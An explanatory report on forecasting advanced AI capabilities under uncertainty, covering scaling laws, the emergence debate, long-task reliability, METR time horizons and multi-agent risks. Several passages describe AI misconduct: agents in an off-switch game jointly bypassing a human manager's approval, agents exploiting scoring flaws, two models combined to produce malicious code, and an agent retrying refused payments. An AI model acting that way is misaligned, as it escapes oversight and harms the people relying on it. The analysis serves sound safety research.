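# Known unknowns in advanced AI: what can and cannot be predicted as tools, autonomy and coordination grow

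## What a known unknown about AI capability is

A known unknown is a question that people can state now but cannot yet answer. One example is how long a task the next AI model will be able to complete on its own. Nobody, including the model's developer, can predict this with much confidence. An unknown unknown is a possibility that nobody has yet thought to ask about.

The distinction matters for AI because AI systems are gaining more tools, working for longer without a person, and increasingly working in groups. Each change raises questions about capability, meaning what a system can do when it tries, under stated conditions. People can precisely state these questions well before they can answer them.

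### Engineers, Rumsfeld and Knight

Engineers were using the distinction by the 1960s. *Adapting to Flexible Response*, a history of American weapons-buying from the OSD Historical Office at the Pentagon, describes a 1968 study, sponsored by the Aerospace Industries Association, on why military projects kept running late and over budget. Hudson Drake, who worked for the manufacturer North American Rockwell, argued that a contractor knows about some technical problems at the outset and can estimate fairly precisely what solving them will cost. He called others "unanticipated unknowns", whose cost nobody can estimate. The C-5A transport plane, for example, needed beryllium brakes after standard steel ones proved inadequate. An error in one estimate tended to grow as work went on, so a single surprise could ruin a whole plan. But the association also found that every project it reviewed had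 needed substantial technical revision during engineering development. Planners can therefore expect surprises and leave room for them without knowing what they will be.

The phrase "known unknown" became famous in February 2002, when a journalist told Donald Rumsfeld, then US defense secretary, that reports showed no direct link between Saddam Hussein's government in Iraq and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld answered that besides the things we know we do not know, there are "the ones we don't know we don't know". In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, he gave the extent of Iran's nuclear programme as an example of a known unknown, a gap that the right questions might fill, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example of an unknown unknown. He had heard a variant of the phrase in the late 1990s from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when both sat on a commission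 on missile threats. Its members worried that intelligence briefers treated a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it was not happening. Some countries' missiles did turn out to be more advanced than this reasoning suggested.

The warning that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is sound but easy to abuse. A search that finds nothing is still evidence of absence, even if it is weak. After the invasion of Iraq, searchers found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Similarly, an AI model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found a way to elicit it. But someone who dismisses every failed test can believe that a model has any ability at all.

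None of this concerns odds. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty by whether the odds can be measured. He used "risk" for cases where the distribution of outcomes over a group of similar instances is known, either by calculation, as with a fair die, or from statistics. For example, a champagne maker cannot tell which bottles will burst, but the proportion that do is nearly constant, so the loss is a regular business cost, like labour or glass. Fire insurance works on the same principle. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases too nearly unique to group. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his works will form an estimate, and may even express his confidence in it as a fraction, but he has no statistics on similar decisions to base the fraction on.

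Knight did not think the line was sharp, because nothing is absolutely unique and anyone willing to be loose about similarity can always put together a class of cases. He also noticed that one person's judgements on all sorts of matters can be treated as a class by asking how often they proved right, as people who score forecasters do today. In a brief aside, he set apart "occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement, which comes close to the unknown unknown.

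The two distinctions are independent. Whether a particular bottle will burst is a known unknown whose odds can be estimated well. What the next AI model will do with a tool that no model has had before is also a known unknown, but its odds can be estimated poorly or not at all, since few cases resemble it. Much of the dispute over predicting AI is about Knight's point on similarity, namely whether the last ten models form a class to which the next one belongs.

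### Agents and their parts

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. In *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) named four properties that make a system more of an agent: pursuing more complex goals, coping with more complex surroundings, planning and adapting for itself, and acting directly rather than only advising. They declined to draw a boundary between agents and other systems. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) still found no generally accepted definition, although Singapore's governance framework has a working one based on planning across several steps.

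In this report, an agent is an AI model run in a loop where it chooses actions, sees the results and continues towards a goal. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the loop as plan, act, observe, repeat, and do not count a system without it as an agent. They add that words like "plan" describe a pattern of outputs and do not imply human-like understanding.

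A tool is anything an agent can use to act or get information, such as a browser, a code interpreter or a payment service. The model only produces output, usually text. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory and instructions. It turns the model's output into actions, such as a click on a web page, and sends the resulting page back to the model. Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the part that runs this loop and "scaffold" for the part that adds tools and memory. The important fact for prediction is that either part can change while the model stays the same.

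Autonomy is how much an agent does, and for how long, without a person deciding or checking. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, so it doesn't simply grow with ability. They grade agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An agent that runs all day in the background with nobody watching has a great deal of autonomy, even if it can use only a calculator and so can affect very little. A much more capable agent has hardly any autonomy if it must ask before every step.

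Capability is also distinct from propensity, which is what a system tends to do when it has a choice. A locksmith can open the neighbours' front door, but predicting whether he will takes different evidence. One clear success is enough to prove a capability, while establishing a propensity requires observing many occasions on which the system could have acted differently. Reliability, which is success on repeated trials, is a third property, and it matters more to most buyers of an agent than the agent's best result.

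Finally, a multi-agent system is several agents whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to cooperate.

### A travel assistant

Suppose a company offers a travel assistant that is a language model with no tools. Someone asks for the cheapest way from Leeds to Lisbon in March, the model replies, and the person decides whether to book. The company can check ten thousand answers and work out how often they are wrong, and for familiar types of question the error rate becomes roughly predictable, like the champagne maker's rate of broken bottles. The company can estimate this rate only imperfectly because, as Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, fluent text can hide weak evidence, and people judge many answers by whether they suit the purpose, on which two checkers may disagree. The company can ask but cannot yet answer whether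 the model's advice is good enough to act on with no person in between, because until now a traveller has always decided whether to act on it.

The company then gives the assistant a browser and a payment card, and it searches, fills in forms and pays. The language model now decides which actions to take, in what order and how many, while the task is running, so nobody can list them in advance. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) bases its definition of an agent on this feature. Test bookings will show how often the assistant gets a date wrong, but not what the new tools make possible beyond booking travel. Toner and colleagues observe that an agent confined to the internet could still hire people through online platforms or order goods to a physical address. It could also subscribe to other software, which would give it a tool the company never supplied. Another open question is the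 assistant's propensity, or what it tends to do, such as whether it stops, asks the traveller or looks for a way round when an airline's website blocks automated visitors.

Past failure is a poor guide to what AI agents will be able to do. At the 2024 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants asked an agent to put a particular book on hold at a particular library branch in Washington. It got both the book and the branch wrong, though it had done the whole errand correctly once before. Anyone who concluded from this failure that agents could not run errands would soon have been wrong.

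Next the company lets the assistant work overnight. A traveller asks at ten in the evening for a two-week trip for six people within a fixed budget, and goes to bed. The model and the tools are the same as before; only the time without supervision has grown. A simple calculation suggests why this is a new case. If every step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% a step, a twenty-step task succeeds about 82% of the time and a two-hundred-step task about 13%. Real agents can do better or worse than this. They may notice a mistake and repair it, or an early mistake, such as a wrong arrival date, may spoil everything booked after it. An agent working all night also has time for things it could not do in ten minutes, such as trying a refused payment in a dozen other ways. Lou and colleagues call this trajectory uncertainty,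 meaning that the path takes shape as the agent proceeds and cannot be fully known before the end. The traveller can ask what the assistant will be able to finish by morning and what else it will have done on the way, but cannot answer either question from a record of short supervised bookings.

In the last stage, the assistant deals with other people's agents. The airline sells seats through one, a hotel bargains through another, and thousands of other travellers have their own assistants. An agent can also hand part of its job to another agent and so become its user, in Feng and colleagues' sense of the word. Reid and colleagues sort such arrangements by who governs them. One organisation may control every agent, several may work under agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. The dangers they list include collective capabilities that no single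 agent has and that nobody sanctioned. For example, if every assistant holds a seat while it compares prices, a few hundred of them can fill a flight that almost nobody intends to take. The company can ask what a group of agents can do that its members cannot. It cannot find the answer by testing its own assistant alone, however thoroughly, and it does not control the other agents it would need to test.

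The assistant in this example may change over time because its developer updates the model, its memory fills up, or someone connects another tool. Lou and colleagues treat this as a distinct form of uncertainty. It especially weakens Knight's remedy of grouping similar instances, because last month's ten thousand bookings can be grouped with this month's only if the assistant is still similar enough.

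### The three questions

The example yields three known unknowns about advanced AI: what systems can do with new tools, what they can do when they work unsupervised for longer, and what groups of agents can do that their members cannot. Each is mainly about capability, though it also raises a question about propensity. The number of cases to test multiplies when these factors combine. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 1,023 possible combinations, even before varying the length of the task or the number of agents, and no developer tests them all.

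These questions concern systems already in use. In late 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and some run in large teams. But software is a favourable case. Reid and colleagues explain that a program can check code automatically and that errors in it surface quickly, which gives developers a clear signal to train on; such a signal is much harder to get in law or long-range planning, and agents do worse there. Travel probably lies somewhere between, since it is easy to verify a booking reference but harder to verify that the holiday suits all six people. Ability in one field is therefore an uncertain guide to ability in another, even when an agent's tools, its time and the other agents it works with stay the same.

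Several kinds of evidence bear on the three questions. Theory comes first, because a good enough theory would let people answer them before anyone built the agent. Next are measured trends, especially in the time horizon (the length of task that a model completes with a given probability), and the record of past forecasts that can now be scored. Then come controlled experiments, which vary an agent's tools, scaffold or computing budget, or put several agents together, and observations of agents in everyday use. The last is a single investigated incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents organised themselves. How planners describe the remaining uncertainty, and how companies and governments write rules under it, depends on how well this evidence answers the three questions.

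## Theory: why average performance can be predictable and particular abilities not

Theory predicts one thing about language models well: how far their average error falls as developers spend more computing power on training. A language model learns by predicting the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, across a huge body of text. Its loss measures how wrong the predictions are. For each token, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the model's overall loss is the average. As computing power *C* grows, loss follows a smooth curve called a scaling law:

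*L*(*C*) = *a* + *bC*⁻ᶜ

The constant *a* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing power, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. Researchers estimate the constants from small models and extend the curve to large ones. If the exponent *c* were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power would remove about 11% of the remaining gap between the loss and *a*.

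*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) reports that models followed such curves very closely over several orders of magnitude, provided that developers increased model size and training data in step with computing power. A developer can therefore estimate the loss a training budget will achieve before spending it, which makes a very expensive training run less risky. But the curve's constants hold only for one training method, so the curve cannot predict the invention of new methods. OpenAI's pretraining loss, for example, fell faster in 2026 than the usual curves implied.

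Ganguli and colleagues mainly argue that people can forecast a model's loss accurately and still be surprised by what it can do. Any one task is a tiny part of what a model predicts, so ability at it can change quickly while the average loss barely moves. Suppose that one token in a million in the training text is the answer to a three-digit sum. With natural logarithms, a model that guesses among a thousand possible answers has a loss of about 7 on those tokens, and a model that can add has a loss near 0. Learning to add would lower the average loss by about 0.000007, too little to notice on the loss curve. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is harder to predict for a particular day than for a season.

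Their clearest example is addition by OpenAI's GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion parameters got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. On a multiple-choice test of language understanding where guessing would give 25%, DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% at every size below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion.

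### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. By this definition, nobody can predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. The idea worried safety researchers because a larger model might acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

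*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the suddenness came mostly from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the scorer gives credit only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability *p*⁵. As *p* rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%.

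They tested this on GPT-3 models. When they rescored the same answers by counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict score but asked many more questions, even the small models did better than chance, at rates too low for the original tests to detect. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scores.

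This explains many of the published graphs well, but the sudden gains still matter. An invoice with one wrong digit is wrong, so users often care most about the strict score. Forecasters should track a finer measure, such as the share of correct digits, because a smooth trend in it can give early notice of a jump in fully correct answers. They can do this only for abilities they have already thought to test.

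Later work shows that scoring explains only some of the suddenness. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), found that some abilities appeared once loss fell past a tipping point, and that using continuous scores did not remove the tipping point. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, jumped, or showed too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate. Small changes in the set-up also mattered. For example, one test of common-sense questions gave a clean curve in one study and an irregular one in another that used fewer answer choices. Lourie and colleagues add that better measurement methods may overcome these problems.

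Chance also affects a model's abilities, because training starts from random numbers and a different random start, or seed, can produce a model with different abilities. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that on some tasks models of the same size fall into two groups, one that does well and one that does badly, but that the distribution of outcomes across seeds changes smoothly with size. A developer that can afford to train its largest model only once gets a single draw from this distribution, so even a perfect theory of this kind could give only the probability that the model will do well on a task.

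In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the models. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, with ten random seeds per size, using copies saved throughout training. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had appeared earlier in the text. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. Within a single run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. Because probability is a continuous measure, all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the jump.

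The leap coincided with a change in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. When Baherwani and colleagues transplanted the later copy's attention patterns into the earlier copy, the earlier copy gained most of the ability. This is good evidence about the cause, but the tasks were very simple and the models were small. The largest had 410 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Nobody has traced an ability such as running a long software project to a mechanism in this way.

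Even so, predictions for particular tasks are improving. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that forecasts a model's scores from its losses on individual tokens, because averaging those losses discards information. The network's average error was 1.99% across 66 tasks, 44% lower than a widely used formula's. As with counting digits, though, the method works only with a test that already exists.

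### Long tasks and the failure rate per step

The travel assistant's chance of completing its overnight job follows the same formula as the chance of getting the five-digit answer right, with steps in place of digits. Over 100 steps, small differences in reliability per step determine whether success is nearly impossible or nearly certain.

| Success rate per step | Success rate on a 100-step task | Number of steps at which success falls to 50% |
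|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |

If an agent fails a tenth as often at each step, it can complete tasks about ten times as long. Someone who watched only 100-step tasks would see the agent fail every time, then succeed on a third of attempts, then succeed on most. They might reasonably call the ability emergent, even though the agent's performance on individual steps had improved steadily.

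Even if the formula were exactly right, forecasting with it would require very precise measurement. Suppose testers run 1,000 steps and see ten failures. The true success rate per step could plausibly be anywhere from about 98.2% to 99.5%, so the chance of completing the 100-step task could be anywhere from about 16% to 61%.

The formula also assumes that agents cannot repair mistakes and that steps fail independently. The first assumption is plainly false for current agents, and the resulting error is large. An agent that gets 90% of steps right but repairs nine in ten of its mistakes has an effective success rate of 99% per step, so its chance of finishing 100 steps is 37% instead of 0.003%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, compared transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were much better at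 adapting to mistakes than older ones, which repeated actions that had already failed.

An agent's successes at different steps are not independent, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that the success rate per step is 99.9% on half of an agent's tasks and 98.1% on the other half. The average is 99%, which would give 37% success on 100-step tasks if all tasks were equally hard. The agent would complete about 53% of them, because it would finish most of the easier ones.

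In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to METR's data. He proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning a fixed chance of failing in each minute of a task, with task length measured by how long a person would take. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Under this model, an agent can do tasks about a third as long at 80% reliability as at 50%, a seventh as long at 90%, and a seventieth as long at 99%.

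For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, METR measured a 50% success horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate, predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and he considered the difference within the margin of error. Across models, however, METR found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts about three times. Agents therefore failed more short tasks and fewer long ones than a constant failure rate would predict. Ord had noted that people's results differed from the model in the same way. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which under the model implies about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual success rate at that length was above 20%.

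By 2026 Ord had changed his mind, concluding that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on" (quoted in Ruiqi Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). If so, an agent that had got through the first hour of a long task would be less likely to fail in the second. But Ruiqi Zhao proves that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish this. Suppose that an agent's half-life is ten minutes on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its success rate would fall steeply with task length at first and then slowly, even though its failure rate within each task never changed. Ord had raised the same possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

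Repeated runs help to distinguish between the explanations. If tasks of the same length were equally hard, two attempts at one task would have the same result no more often than attempts at two different tasks of that length. In METR's data, all runs of a given task by a given agent had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. So tasks differ a great deal in ways that length does not capture.

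The same step may also be harder in a longer task. In four experiments with two openly available models, Ruiqi Zhao doubled the number of steps and scored only the steps that both versions shared. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version every time, and the largest cause seemed to be the longer lists that the models had to read. The exercises were artificial, but given these results, a company cannot safely forecast failures on long bookings by assuming the same failure rate per step as on short ones.

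### Counting sequences and pairs

The previous calculations concern tasks that somebody has specified. New tools also create other possible tasks, and the number of these grows quickly. An agent that makes five tool calls in a row, choosing each time among 10 tools, has 10⁵, or 100,000, possible sequences. With 100 tools it has 100⁵, or 10 billion. At one test a second, testing every sequence would take a little over a day with 10 tools and about 317 years with 100. Both counts are too low, because they treat every use of a browser as the same action, whatever page the agent opens.

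The number of possible connections among agents grows more slowly, but still quickly. A group of *n* agents can have at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2 two-way connections, one for each pair, so 45 agents can have up to 990 and 1,200 agents up to 719,400. If one of the 1,200 agents is the coordinator and the others report only to it, there are 1,199 connections.

Such counts limit how much testing can cover, since even a hundredfold increase in tests does not keep up with a tenfold increase in tools. But they do not measure ability. The 26 letters of the alphabet can form almost 12 million five-letter strings, but very few are words. Similarly, most sequences of tool calls achieve nothing, and many of the rest achieve the same thing. An agent with 100 tools is not 100,000 times as capable as one with 10, and may be no more capable if the extra tools duplicate the old ones.

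Testing a random sample of sequences can miss many harmful ones. If testers try 3,000 sequences at random and none does harm, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand would, but one in a thousand of 10 billion sequences is still 10 million. An agent also picks sequences that seem likely to work, so it may often use one that testers would almost never draw at random. People search selectively as well. Ganguli and colleagues describe the video game AI Dungeon, whose makers had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. With the right inputs, players got it to discuss any topic, which gave them access to GPT-3's general abilities.

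### From one agent to a group

The properties of single agents need not carry over to groups, so a developer cannot rely on testing each agent alone and adding up the results. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives reasons for this, including that errors build up between agents that each do fairly well. In a small experiment, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and, after each rewrite, answered factual questions from the text. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is now very old, but losing about 6% of the remaining facts at each rewrite is enough to produce this fall, and the same arithmetic applies to any long chain.

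This kind of accumulation is predictable from the parts. Hammond and colleagues use "emergent" only for behaviour that a group shows but none of its members does, as when termites build a mound that no single termite could. A group might gain a capability because its members make up for one another's limits. For example, one narrow system might plan research, another predict the properties of molecules and a third synthesise chemicals, and together they could design dangerous compounds. More speculatively, a group might act as if it had a goal. Moderation bots that each only filter posts or increase engagement might together steadily shift the political views of a site's users.

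The evidence for these two possibilities is very uneven. On capability, Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024), who paired a strong model that refused harmful requests with a weak one that complied. Neither model alone produced the requested malicious code more than 3% of the time, but together they did so 43% of the time. This shows that two models that are safe separately can be unsafe together. However, the method relied on an attacker to divide up the work, so the capability did not arise spontaneously. On group goals, Hammond and colleagues call their discussion speculative, and in February 2025 they knew of no example among advanced AI agents.

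The off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised in 2017, gives a mathematical result for one propensity, corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction, for instance by letting a person stop it. In the game, an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off, and it is unsure how much the person would value the action. If the person never errs, waiting blocks only harmful actions, so the agent waits. If the person sometimes errs, waiting can lead to a worse outcome, so the agent waits only if it is uncertain enough about the action's value. If its belief about that value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, it waits when |*μ*| ≤ *σ*²/2*β*, where a larger *β* means a more error-prone person.

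In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) ask whether a group of corrigible agents is corrigible. In their example, *σ* and *β* both equal 1, and two agents each control an advertising campaign under one marketing manager. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. Since 0.48 is below the threshold of 0.5, each agent would wait if alone. If both campaigns run, they split one budget 40/60, so their joint value is a weighted average of their separate values.

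Suppose both agents are waiting. The first expects 0.39 if it keeps waiting and 0.41 if it launches at once, because launching stops the manager from running only the other campaign. Once the first launches, the second expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. The only stable outcome is that both bypass the manager, although each would expect more if both waited.

Corrigibility carries over to any number of agents when the value of acting together is the sum of the separate values. But Agrawal and colleagues show that a small departure from that sum is enough to break it. If acting together adds a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent that expects 0.40 from its own action effectively expects 0.55, which is above the threshold, so it will not wait.

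The advertising example depends on beliefs set just inside the threshold. Its agents also choose at the same time, cannot communicate and never revise their beliefs. Real language-model agents may not calculate expected values. So the theorem shows that testing agents one by one cannot guarantee a corrigible group, but it does not show how often groups will fail. Agrawal and colleagues say that they found the same failure under many other ways of combining values, and they consider it the norm.

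An earlier draft of their paper has a simpler case that matters more for testing. Two nations' AI systems face a cyber crisis, and each gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act without it. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are stable outcomes, because neither system gains by switching alone. Testers could therefore watch the two systems wait a hundred times and still see them act the next time, with no change in either system except in what it expected the other to do.

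### Checkers that share blind spots

A common remedy for unreliable agents is to have other agents check their work. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of errors. If they miss errors independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of errors get past all three. If they are identical, they all miss the same errors, and 10% still get through. Knowing each checker's miss rate is therefore not enough to predict whether the combined rate will be 0.1%, 10% or something in between.

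A small overlap in what the checkers miss can account for most of the errors that get through. If 1% of errors are invisible to all three, and the checkers miss the others independently, about 1.1% of errors get through, roughly ten times the rate for independent checkers. Adding more checkers of the same kind could never bring the rate below 1%.

Real models are far from independent. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on a test of over 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If the models were independent, we would expect no such questions, even if each model got 70% of the test wrong. Some of the overlap must come from questions that are hard for every model, and a few questions may have faulty official answers. But on one question all 37 models chose the same one of nine wrong answers, which difficulty alone does not explain.

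Better models do not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong. As models improve, each checker misses fewer errors, but adding a second checker may help less than it used to. A likely cause of these shared errors, according to Hammond and colleagues, is that a few companies supply the models behind most agents, and the models' training data overlap heavily. Agents that can see one another's answers may also conform, as experiments on groups have found. Shared errors are likely to be most common when the checkers are copies of the agent whose work they check, because whatever caused its mistake may also stop them from noticing it.

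Testing each checker separately cannot reveal any of this. Developers have to plant known errors, run all three checkers on the same errors, and count how many all three miss. Even then, the result applies only to the kinds of error they thought to plant.

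## Measured trends in how long and how well agents work alone

Theory explains why the length of task an agent can finish may grow quickly, but it cannot predict that length for the next model. Forecasters can instead measure existing models and extend the trend. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure for this. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that engineers, researchers and businesspeople widely share METR's chart, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Whether the chart supports such a forecast depends on how METR makes it.

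### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR first times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are skilled professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. One task, described by Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, is to make a program for testing trades run faster on graphics chips, which takes a programmer about eight hours.

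METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by people who completed it successfully. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses expert estimates or bases its estimate on the time someone took while checking the task.

METR then puts the model in a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in a larger set. Software scores the results. METR's staff also look for runs where the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and rescore them.

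The next step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on the shortest tasks to near-certain failure on the longest. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of task length, so going from 10 minutes to 20 counts as the same step as going from 10 hours to 20. If a task takes a person time *t*, the agent's probability of success is

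*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length *t* at which the agent has a one-half probability of success, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which (*t*/*h*)ᵝ equals one quarter. If *h* is 60 minutes and *β* is 1, which is close to the fit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

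The 50% and 80% horizons are not independent measurements, because only two numbers describe the whole curve. One of the method's main authors points out in a note on its limitations (METR, 2026) that if a model gets better at very hard tasks, the fitted curve flattens, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has not become worse at anything.

A time horizon measures the length of a task by how long it takes people, not how long it takes the agent. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour task may take an agent much less than two hours. A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds about half the time across two-hour tasks, but its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third,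 and had mixed results on the rest. A company that simply reruns a failed job will therefore often see it fail again.

### How fast horizons have grown

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the task set, increasing it from 170 to 228 tasks and raising the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest.

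| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

With the new tasks, the doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, but it was 131 days when METR counted only models since 2023, and 89 days when it counted only models since 2024. If these trends continued for a year, horizons would grow about 3.6 times at the first rate, 7 times at the second and 17 times at the third.

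Some of the acceleration came from the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones. Changing the tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

The time-horizon scale may have exaggerated progress in 2024. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both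 are tenfold increases, and steady improvement would look faster in the easier range. Leading models were crossing that range in 2024, which could explain some of that year's fast growth. It does not explain the growth since then, because the relationship above 30 minutes is close to linear.

There was probably also a real acceleration. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures of capability, including METR's. The best fit used two lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. After an initial jump, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as ordinary ones. But several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise rate. Someone extending the old trend in early 2024 could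 not have known that reasoning models would start a steeper one.

### Projecting a year ahead from Claude Mythos Preview

By spring 2026 the best models could do nearly all of METR's tasks. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model completes and some longer ones that it fails. Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest tasks, so few remained that could set an upper limit on its horizon. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20 hours.

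The problem worsened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put an early version at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. If a model completes three of five such tasks, its true success rate at that length could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on these tasks are unreliable.

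Still, a planner in April 2026 could have estimated the horizon a year later as *H*₀ × 2^(365/*d*), where *H*₀ is the starting horizon and *d* is the doubling time in days. AI Productivity's *AI Forecaster Ajeya Cotra Says Agent Capabilities Are Doubling Every 3.5 Months* gives two plausible doubling times: 212 days, the average from 2019 to 2025, and 3.5 months (about 105 days), the rate in early 2026.

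| Horizon in April 2026 | A year later, doubling every 212 days | A year later, doubling every 105 days |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours (low end) | 28 hours | 95 hours |
| 16 hours | 53 hours | 178 hours |
| 55 hours (high end) | 181 hours | about 610 hours |

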